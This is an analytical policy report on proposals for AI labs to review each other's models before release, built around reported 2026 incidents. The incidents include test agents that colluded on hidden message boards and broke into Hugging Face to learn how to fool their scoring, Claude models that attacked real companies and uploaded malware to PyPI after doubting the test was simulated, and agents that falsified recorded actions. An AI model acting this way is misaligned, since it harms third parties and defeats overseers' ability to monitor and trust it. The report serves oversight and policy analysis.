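"Release" needs a definition too. Musk believed that Anthropic had Mythos ready in February, about two months before its partners got it and four before the public got Fable. A review just before either launch would have come too late to cover earlier use by Anthropic's own staff. Musk was also certain that by July Anthropic had something much better, still unreleased.

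Musk also gave no standard for what should delay a launch. He used phrases such as "very dangerous" and "security risk", which Anthropic and Amazon's researchers could have applied differently to the same jailbreak. It is unclear whether these phrases cover a model that cheats on half its tasks. Such a model might not be a security risk in itself, but a customer who gave it access to important files would want to know about the cheating. Without an agreed scale, the decision would stay with the developer until a competitor persuaded the government to overrule it.

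Musk did not say whether the labs would publish their results. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in 2025, so outsiders could see where each lab's tests had favoured its own models. If reviews stayed private, the public would not know whether a lab had released a model over its competitors' objections. Some details would have to remain secret, at least until the developer had fixed any faults, but the labs could publish a short statement of who had tested the model and whether they had recommended a delay. Hassabis encouraged developers to publish model cards, but he also did not say whether the standards body would publish its findings.

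The proposal includes no stated penalty for a lab that stays out of the reviews. The other labs could refuse to share their models with it, which would give a lab that wanted to see its rivals' unreleased models some reason to join. They could also test its models after release, as any customer can, but neither response would stop the lab from releasing a model.

| | Hassabis's standards body | Musk's peer review |
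|---|---|---|
| Testers | The body's own experts, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Competing labs |
| Models covered | Those above set benchmark scores | New frontier models, with no fixed threshold |
| Time for review | Up to 30 days | One or two weeks |
| If testers find a danger | Once review is mandatory, no US release until the model passes | Competitors recommend a delay; government acts if the developer refuses |
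| Chinese labs | Must eventually pass to enter the US market | Review others and submit their own models |
| Lab that stays out | No penalty at first, later no access to the US market | No stated penalty |
| Intended start | By the end of 2026 | Immediately |

The two plans could work together. Competitors could start with informal reviews and pass their best tests to the standards body once it opened. Their tests would be especially useful in the first round, because a developer can't train a model to pass a test it has never seen. But the developer runs the API, so it could record every prompt its competitors sent. By the next release it might know many of their tests, and the reviewers would need new ones.

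## July to September 2026: break-ins during testing and what peer review would have caught

On 21 July 2026, the day after Musk's interview in Texas, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an internal test of the models' hacking skills. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. A review held a week or two before launch would probably have come too late to prevent much of the harm, and OpenAI had never planned to launch the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

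### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent, a copy of a model working through one task, was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

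The agents apparently wanted to cheat. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among them. Agents stuck on impossible tasks soon worked out the hidden codes by other means, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found the codes. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in its first statement (2026) that the models were after the test solutions, and its August account gives both motives. The attack gained the agents nothing, because the scoring software did not check how they found the codes.

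Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

Hugging Face detected the intruders first. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By then the agents had also gained control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

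OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In late May one of its teams noticed that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents then overloaded the shared service. On 5 July security staff took it offline and revoked the agents' access, but those leading the response did not realise how much the agents were cooperating. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

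METR's investigation is the best outside evidence about the break-in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove unpublished information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It could not run the research model, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. METR warned that Sol might have made mistakes or even misled it. METR's count of the agents is probably about right, since it could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, but its account of their motives depends more on interpretation.

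### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR. In every case, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

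Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database of customer or business records. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public store of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

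At first Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September Anthropic thought Claude had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs about 1% of the time during the run.

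The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the software, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet. A properly sealed test would have prevented the harm but would not have fixed the model's tendency to go ahead even after saying the target might be real.

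A rival lab might have found the fault. Anthropic's own checks before release did not reveal anything so severe, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. A rival could detect rates like these within a week if it thought of the test. It would also need a version without the public safeguards, since Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the first three break-ins.

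### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model was Muse Spark, and Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a full account after its investigation.

Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found in public in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified all the affected labs in late July. Google did not publicly confirm the break-ins until 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them.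 Willison (2026), a blog that tracks such incidents, quotes Google as saying that they did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm. The blog also records that an OpenAI model attacked a real website in another Irregular test.

TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google has not identified the Gemini model involved, so it is impossible to tell how close that model was to launch.

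### Whether a review before launch would have started in time

The other cases are easier to compare with Musk's timetable, although Anthropic has dated some of them only roughly.

| Harm | Date | Model and its stage of release | Would a review one or two weeks before launch have started in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's research model, in internal testing and never intended for release | No, because there was no launch to review |
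| Smaller part in the same break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, public since 9 July | Yes |
| Attack on a company with the fictional target's name | April 2026 or later | Opus 4.7, in a test of a kind Anthropic runs before release | Uncertain, probably not |
| Malicious software on PyPI | April 2026 or later | Mythos 5, in a test of the same kind | Uncertain, probably not |
| Break-in after scanning 9,000 targets | April 2026 or later | Anthropic's research model, in internal testing | No, unless Anthropic was about to release it |
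| Break-in after failing to abandon a task | January 2026 | An early version of Opus 4.6, in testing | Probably not, since reviewers would expect a nearly finished model |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the one clear case in which a review would have come before the attack, but reviewers could easily have missed the problem. The White House had cleared the model after technical tests, and days later the model was helping with an attack led by the research model's agents. To find the problem, competitors would have had to give GPT-5.6 Sol impossible tasks, turn off its filters and let it meet other agents that were already cheating. They would have learned much less from ordinary access. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

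The uncertain answers for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 depend on exactly when the tests took place. But the developer would usually have run many of its hacking tests before competitors received a nearly finished model.

Some harm came even earlier, during training. Willison describes September reports that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language. Other OpenAI agents spent weeks exchanging messages on public wikis while working on research tasks.

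More time before launch would not solve this. Peer review shares this gap with Hassabis's standards body and the White House framework, neither of which would have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

A review of one model might still have made the next one safer. If competitors had found Claude's recklessness in Opus 4.7, Anthropic could have changed its training or tightened its tests before it tried Mythos 5. But Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour in its own system cards, so another warning might have made little difference.

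### Whether regular calls would have spread the warning

Musk's proposed calls might have helped more than his proposed reviews, judging by the dates. If OpenAI had told the other labs in early June that its agents were reaching the internet from closed tests, Anthropic could have found the open connection weeks sooner, since it found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look. Irregular had worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If Anthropic had noticed its January incident at the time and mentioned it on a call, Google might have checked its tests before Gemini broke into three companies in May.

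However, labs can share only what they know and are willing to admit. Anthropic did not know about the January case until August, and the people leading OpenAI's response in early July had not understood what its agents were doing. A lab would need to send people who knew what was happening in its tests and had permission to talk about embarrassing failures. Google might have been more open on a private call than it was in public.

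People also have to act on a warning for it to help. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute still began the internet-connected tests in which models tried to deceive real people.

### More tests, more places for accidents

Peer review could also cause accidents of this kind. That too is an inference, but it has some support, since Anthropic's four incidents, as well as Meta's and Google's, all happened in tests that an outside company built or ran. If five labs reviewed one another's models, each new model would run in four more places. All four reviewers would want its safeguards reduced to make their hacking tests realistic.

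After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and wrote rules for the organisations that run them. Under these rules, listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), tests should normally have no internet access. Before the real test, the tester should have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and should confirm that each task is solvable. The instructions should limit what the model may do, and software should monitor every run and stop it if the model exceeds those limits.

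Other labs have the staff to follow such rules, but preparing a secure test could take up much of a one-week review, so they would need to have it ready before the model arrived. They could instead run all the hacking tests at one well-protected site, preferably one the developer doesn't run, so that the developer couldn't see its rivals' tests.

### Checks that would reach internal use

A check on internal use has to begin when a lab first lets a new model run code or use other tools, in training or testing, and it has to cover models that the lab never plans to sell. Continuous monitoring can do both. OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

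OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alarms, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the system had rated the June alarm that severe, the staff who received it would have needed a much better reason to let the test continue under this rule.

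Monitoring also has weaknesses. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning contained a persuasive argument that everything was simulated. METR found that about 7% of the agents it studied had falsified some of their recorded actions, though only in small experiments. A lab under pressure to finish a model may ignore a correct alarm.

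Outside auditors could address that last problem. Before a dangerous test, they could confirm that the environment was sealed, the monitoring worked and someone on duty had the authority to stop the run. They could then inspect the records regularly, whether or not a launch was approaching. The Decoder reports that METR wants labs to log misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks, with wide access to staff and records, to investigate incidents at Anthropic. That is better than six days at OpenAI, though both investigations came after the harm.

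Government could make such checks compulsory. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing frontier models, requirements to contain them and a duty to disclose failures. These rules could cover tests of models that never go on sale.

Competitors would be a poor choice for this work because they would need to see how a lab trains its models as well as what the finished models can do. OpenAI kept some details of its research model's training out of METR's published report to protect its intellectual property, and it would be very unlikely to show them to xAI.

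## September 2026: Musk's detailed version and the objections to it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the summer's break-ins called for more than safer test procedures, and on 12 September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down. Musk agreed within hours but later explained that he had agreed only in part. On 14 September he again proposed peer review as something the labs could start at once.

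### Amodei's call and Musk's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the start of summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

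Amodei wanted the labs to improve capabilities more slowly and spend the time gained, ideally a year or two, on alignment. He did not ask them to stop training models. The pause that Musk and others had demanded in 2023 still made little sense to him, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

Under his plan, each frontier lab would host a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, and give them lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the finished models and how the lab trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

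Many people inside the labs already wanted something similar. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

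Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). President Trump called the whole concern a "sick conspiracy".

Musk said at the summit that he had not meant to endorse Amodei's whole plan. An interviewer had asked whether his endorsement referred to Amodei's description of the dangers or to his remedy. In 李's abridged Chinese transcript, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, Musk replies that he had perhaps said more than he should have, and that few people had noticed his later clarification on X. He had meant that AI was already very dangerous and that the risk could grow exponentially as models improved.

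Accounts differ on who complained during the session that the labs warn of a 10% chance of human extinction while asking investors how many shares they would like. 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) attributes the remark to Musk, but the transcript attributes it to an interviewer. In both accounts, Musk thinks people should believe the labs when they call their own models dangerous.

### The version at the All-In Summit

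Musk spoke by video on 14 September to the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by a technology podcast. He wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* (2026), relaying a CNBC report. The list omits Amazon, although his best example in July of a competitor finding a fault was that Amazon had discovered the Fable jailbreak.

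The main addition was the test harness, the software that runs a set of tests on a model and records the results. Musk said every lab has one to check whether a model will help build biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceive people. The News International's *Elon Musk’s bold AI safety idea* (2026) reports that he called "everyone applying everyone else's test harness" probably the best available safety measure.

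Suppose Google has a new model almost ready. It gives the other labs API access, and each runs its own harness, software that sends the model thousands of prompts and scores the answers. Anthropic's harness might show that the model gives useful help with a nerve agent when asked in Welsh. Anthropic then tells Google, which can fix the fault. If Google does nothing, Anthropic can announce that it considers the model unsafe.

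Musk thought that such an announcement would expose the developer to enormous legal liability. 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026) describes this as the pressure that would make the scheme binding in practice. In July he had relied on the government to make it binding. The change was sensible, since the president had just dismissed the problem and the legal basis for June's action against Anthropic was weak.

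Liability would give a developer some reason to heed a rival's published warning. A negligence plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant should have foreseen the harm, and a warning that included the prompts would make that much easier. But courts award damages only after somebody has suffered harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. An American court would also have trouble collecting from a Chinese lab that had posted its model's files online.

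*Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a single shared harness, but Musk's own words imply that each lab would bring a different one. Musk's argument depends on the harnesses being different, because a developer that keeps adjusting a model to do well on one set of tests may make it better at those tests but no safer otherwise. Musk compared the developer to an author who can no longer see the mistakes in a manuscript and needs someone else to proofread it.

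He admitted that the method would be imperfect but thought it would make finding problems far more likely. The improvement depends on how much the harnesses differ. If eight rival harnesses each had a 30% chance of exposing a particular fault, and those chances were independent, at least one would expose it 94% of the time. But the labs look for many of the same dangers and read the same research. If all eight harnesses caught and missed exactly the same faults, the figure would stay at 30%. Extra reviewers also produce extra false alarms. If each wrongly flagged a safe model 5% of the time, again independently, about one safe model in three would get at least one false warning.

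Musk also suggested making the harnesses open source so that more companies could use them. Developers could then train their models on the tests, which would undo part of the benefit. To prevent this, the labs could publish the software but keep the questions secret, which would also avoid making prompts about nerve agents public.

The scheme would not need new legislation, and Musk said the labs did not have to convene the United Nations to begin. He compared it to the film industry's rating system. He acknowledged that more regulation might follow and that Congress might eventually create a regulator.

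Musk cited the Hugging Face attack as his main reason for urgency and concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions. That conclusion is too strong, since some of the agents in the attack refused to take part.

### Responses to the proposal

None of xAI's rivals had agreed to the scheme when StartupCafe reported on it on 16 September, and none appears to have agreed since. The Chinese companies, which Musk did not name, do not appear to have replied publicly. xAI does not appear to have gone first by offering its rivals early access to Grok 4.7, which it released later that month.

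Anthropic and OpenAI had already chosen a different outside check, the embedded evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. A lab has good reasons to prefer evaluators to competitors. Evaluators don't sell competing products, and they can watch models that only the lab's own staff use. They are also easier for a lab to accept, since it invites them and can negotiate what they publish, as OpenAI did with METR after the Hugging Face attack. Musk's version has the advantage that a lab could not pick a more agreeable reviewer.

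Independent experts mostly commented on the wider question of how labs could slow down together. In July, experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs therefore wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Competitors can't easily be neutral, but they could provide some of the evidence needed to verify a slowdown, for instance by showing that a new model presented as a modest step was a large advance.

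Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the same summit that AI safety is primarily an engineering problem. He thought companies should concentrate on building the technology safely instead of slowing the whole industry, according to 凤凰网. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and Huang has often dismissed predictions of an AI catastrophe. His view is still easier to reconcile with peer review than with Amodei's plan, because engineers in other fields routinely have outsiders test their work. However, his view doesn't address the decision that follows a failed test. Engineers can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but someone still has to decide whether that is often enough to delay a launch worth billions of dollars.

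The Trump administration's position also suited Musk better than Amodei. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the private sector should manage these risks. The labs could have taken his remark as permission to begin testing each other's models, but it would not protect them from a competition lawsuit.

### Trade secrets and distillation

An interviewer at the summit asked Musk whether companies would use the tests to extract information from each other or steal innovations. Musk replied that a test harness logs everything it does, so any attempt at distillation or theft should be easy to see.

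The crudest copying would show up in logs, because two million questions from a reviewer about programming and school mathematics would look nothing like tests of whether the model would help someone make biological weapons.

However, useful distillation can take far fewer answers than that. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an openly available model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini, and roughly doubled its score on a difficult mathematics competition. A genuine safety review can easily produce that many answers, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

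The content of the answers matters more than the number. Training on a thousand refusals to explain nerve agents would improve a competitor's model very little, but training on a thousand complete solutions to hard hacking or biology problems, with the reasoning visible and the safeguards off, could improve it a great deal. A reviewer needs that kind of access to find out what a model could do if misused, so the most valuable tests also produce the answers most useful for copying the model.

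The logs also don't record what a reviewer does with the answers afterwards. xAI could test an OpenAI model in March, keep the answers and train Grok on them in September. OpenAI's logs would show an ordinary review, and OpenAI would need to see xAI's training data to prove that xAI had used the answers. Musk made his partial admission of distillation only under questioning in court.

Reviewers would also learn commercially useful information without copying any answers. If they noticed that a rival's new model was poor at long coding tasks, they could tell their sales department, or their lab could bring forward its own launch. Logs wouldn't show what reviewers told colleagues in person, so Musk's reply is a fair answer to large-scale copying but a weak one to the rest of the objection.

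### Exaggeration and silence

A simple example shows how the same two labs could have a motive to exaggerate each other's faults or to ignore them.

Suppose that two labs, North and South, review each other's new models at the same time. If South reports a fault in North's model, North has to delay its launch, which costs it 4, in tens of millions of dollars. South gains 3 from customers who would otherwise have gone to North. The same holds in reverse. Each lab then faces these results:

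| | South reports a fault | South stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **North reports a fault** | North −1, South −1 | North +3, South −4 |
| **North stays silent** | North −4, South +3 | North 0, South 0 |

If the labs expect to do this only once, each does better by reporting a fault, whatever the other does. North gets 3 instead of 0 if South is silent, and loses 1 instead of 4 if South reports. This is true whether or not the fault is real. Both labs therefore report something, both launches slip, and both labs end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the same idea to explain why no lab wants to slow down alone.

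The labs would meet again every couple of months, which changes the best strategy. They could reach an understanding, perhaps without discussing it, that neither will object to the other's models. A lab that broke this understanding would gain 3 once, then lose 1 in every later round as the other retaliated. Three such rounds, or six months at six releases a year, would cancel the gain, so any lab that expects to survive longer than that does better by staying silent. Again, the labs' profits don't depend on whether the faults are real. If they are, the public gets two dangerous models that two expert reviewers have apparently examined without complaint.

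Such a truce would be harder to keep among nine labs than between two, since any of the eight reviewers could break it. Each reviewer would also gain less from raising a false alarm, because the delayed lab's customers would spread among all its competitors. But a reviewer might be careless because it believed seven others were also checking the model.

Much more than a fortnight's sales could be at stake. 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic was seeking to raise up to $100 billion by selling shares to the public. A rival that called Anthropic's newest model unsafe in the week of the sale could do the company enormous damage, even if Anthropic refuted the claim a month later. The rival would also risk a lawsuit, because American law lets a company sue over false and damaging statements about its products. That risk should discourage fabricated claims, but it might also lead a cautious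 legal department to suppress a well-founded warning.

Anthropic's praise of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 is still the best evidence that rivals can review each other fairly. But neither lab could delay the other's launch then, so each had much less to gain from exaggerating the other's problems than it would under Musk's plan.

### Competition law

American law allows competitors to cooperate on safety, but peer review would bring them close to conduct the law forbids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges over them. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies and customers harmed by a violation can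 sue for three times their losses.

An agreement to delay products would be the greatest legal risk for the labs. If nine companies promised not to release a model until the others were satisfied, a court might treat the promise as an agreement to limit output, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied, in effect, that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that agreed to delay their models because racing makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

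Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that reads a rival's report and decides by itself to wait is much safer legally. Musk's version mostly leaves that decision with the developer, but it becomes riskier if several rivals jointly threaten to denounce a model unless its developer holds it back.

A separate problem is that a reviewer would learn what a competitor was about to launch, and roughly when, just by receiving access. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to information exchanges, but they are more suspicious when a few companies dominate the market and when the information concerns future products. Both would be true of frontier AI. An unreleased model would also reveal far more about a company's plans than the jailbreaks that Frontier Model Forum members already exchange.

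The Supreme Court has dealt with a competitor that misused a safety review. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes safety rules for boilers, and an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices helped run the committee that interpreted them. He helped obtain a letter from the society that cast doubt on a new competitor's device, and his company's sales staff used the letter to put off customers. In 1982 the Court held the society itself liable because the people responsible had appeared to be acting on its behalf. Any organisation that ran peer review for AI would therefore need to check a rival's warning before endorsing it.

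The labs could reduce the legal risk without a new law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures. Companies that notify the government of a venture in advance can also limit any damages to actual losses. Joint safety testing might qualify, but an agreement on launch dates almost certainly would not. The labs could also ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge their plan.

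Only Congress could grant a full exemption, such as the one in Thomas's plan for a FINRA-like body. Amodei wrote in September that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging" and would require government support, but he was referring to limits on the pace of progress, which need an agreement to hold products back. Peer review would be easier to defend if each developer made its own release decisions.

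### Export controls and security in China

Musk told the summit that the labs should probably reach an agreement with China. He expected China to accept but gave no evidence for this. Trump was due to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping the following week, and experts thought a sweeping deal on AI unlikely, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*.

American export controls cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. They can apply even inside the United States, because the government may treat giving controlled information to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country. Musk's reviewers would receive only a model's answers, which may not legally count as an export. But the Commerce Department used its export powers against Fable anyway, and an American lab would be unwise to assume it won't do so again. Some answers,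 such as a working design for part of a nuclear weapon, could themselves count as controlled information, and more realistic tests are more likely to produce them.

The Commerce Department also restricts exports to particular companies. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, one of China's leading labs, to the list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The three or four Chinese companies in Musk's proposal might therefore not all face the same rules.

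The tests could be a greater security problem than the models. When an American lab runs its tests through a Chinese company's API, it sends its prompts to that company's computers. A good test for biological weapons shows which steps American experts consider most difficult, and a good hacking test may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed. The Chinese developer would receive all of this and get a fairly clear idea of what American labs don't know how to test. Chinese labs would run the same risk when testing American models, and their government might object for the same reasons.

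Amodei called competition with China the hardest dilemma, because Chinese companies might catch up while American ones slowed down. This is a serious objection to a slowdown of a year or two, but a much weaker one to a review of a week or two, which American labs could carry out among themselves without losing much of their lead. They would learn nothing in advance about Chinese models, but they could test any that the developers later published.

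### The amount of reviewing

Peer review would also take a great deal of work. Suppose nine labs take part, the five American ones and four from China, and each has six major releases a year. If all eight rivals review each of the 54 models, there are 432 reviews a year, or 48 per lab. At two weeks per review, each lab would do 96 weeks of reviewing a year, so it would have about two reviews under way at any time. At one week per review, it would have about one.

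A company the size of Google could manage two reviews at once. But the average understates the workload at busy times, because labs often launch models within days of each other to avoid falling behind. If four rivals had models ready in the same fortnight, a lab would have to do four reviews, possibly while preparing its own launch. Its best testers would then have to choose between testing a competitor's model and testing the one their employer was responsible for.

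Every lab would also have the same load, whatever its size. xAI would have to do 48 reviews a year for its rivals, although the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence in July that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A lab in that position could simply run its harness and forward the scores without checking them. The errors of OpenAI's automatic grader in 2025 showed how misleading unchecked scores can be.

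Developers would have extra work as well. Each would receive eight reports on every model shortly before its launch, or 48 reports a year. Staff would have to reproduce the faults, work out which reports described the same problem, and fix the serious faults without creating new ones. The reviews would probably find more faults than a lab could fix before the launch.

### Rules that would answer the strongest objections

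The labs could give their harnesses to a neutral host, such as CAISI, which would run the tests on the new model and keep the answers. Reviewers could read the failures on the host's computers but could not take copies away. This would protect the developer from distillation much better than logs would. The reviewers would also have to be separate from the people who plan their own lab's products, an arrangement companies already use when they examine each other's confidential records before a merger.

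The host could also act as a referee, repeating any test that a reviewer reported as a failure and comparing each reviewer's report with the full results. In the example of North and South, suppose the host imposes a penalty of 5 for a false alarm or for concealing a serious fault. A false alarm gains a lab 3, so raising one stops being worthwhile once the host catches more than 60% of them. Mutual silence is easier to deter. It saves each lab the loss of 1 that comes when both report, so it stops being worthwhile once the host catches more than 20% of concealed faults. The penalty for false alarms should apply only to wrong evidence, not to honest opinions about how serious a fault is, because reviewers would otherwise keep their doubts to themselves.

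Drawing three reviewers by lot for each model would make the work manageable. The total would fall from 432 reviews to 162, or 18 per lab, and a lab would usually have no more than one under way at a time. Labs would also find it harder to trade favours if they did not know who would review them next. But three reviewers would be more likely than eight to miss a fault. If each harness again has an independent 30% chance of exposing a fault, three would expose it 66% of the time, compared with 94% for eight.

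To comply with competition law, reviewers should report what they found and leave the launch date to the developer. The developer should have to answer each serious finding in writing before release, and the host should retest any fixes. If the developer released the model against advice, the host could publish a short statement saying so, which would be taken more seriously than a rival's announcement and be less likely to lead to a lawsuit between competitors.

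American labs would do best to begin without the Chinese labs. Each country could set up its own host, and at first the hosts could exchange only their methods and fault severity ratings, not the prompts.

A host with staff, computers and the power to impose penalties would take time to set up, and it would look much like the standards body Hassabis proposed, with the labs supplying the tests. Musk wanted something faster. Two labs on reasonably good terms, such as xAI and Anthropic, could start by exchanging one unreleased model each. CAISI would keep the records, and both companies would agree beforehand to publish the other's findings.

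## Film ratings, nuclear power and chemicals: how other industries have policed themselves

According to 李, Musk told the All-In Summit that having competitors check each other had worked fairly well in films and video games. Both industries set up ratings to keep the government out, but competitors don't assign them. Nuclear power is a closer model for peer review, because American utilities have lent staff to inspect each other's plants since the 1980s.

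### Film and video game ratings

States and cities had censored films for decades. In April 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could ban the sale to minors of material that adults were free to buy. The studios' trade association expected new local laws and introduced its own age ratings that November. Video game publishers acted under pressure from Congress, where senators held hearings in December 1993 on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* and soon introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. The publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, and the bill went no further.

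A board of parents watches each film and votes on its rating. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry, call this board "wholly independent". That slightly overstates its independence, since the trade association runs the system with cinema owners. People from studios and cinemas also sit on the panel that hears appeals, the only stage at which a studio's competitors have a say. For games sold on disc, the ESRB uses at least three trained raters with no ties to the industry. They usually judge a game from a questionnaire and a video of its most extreme content, both supplied by the publisher.

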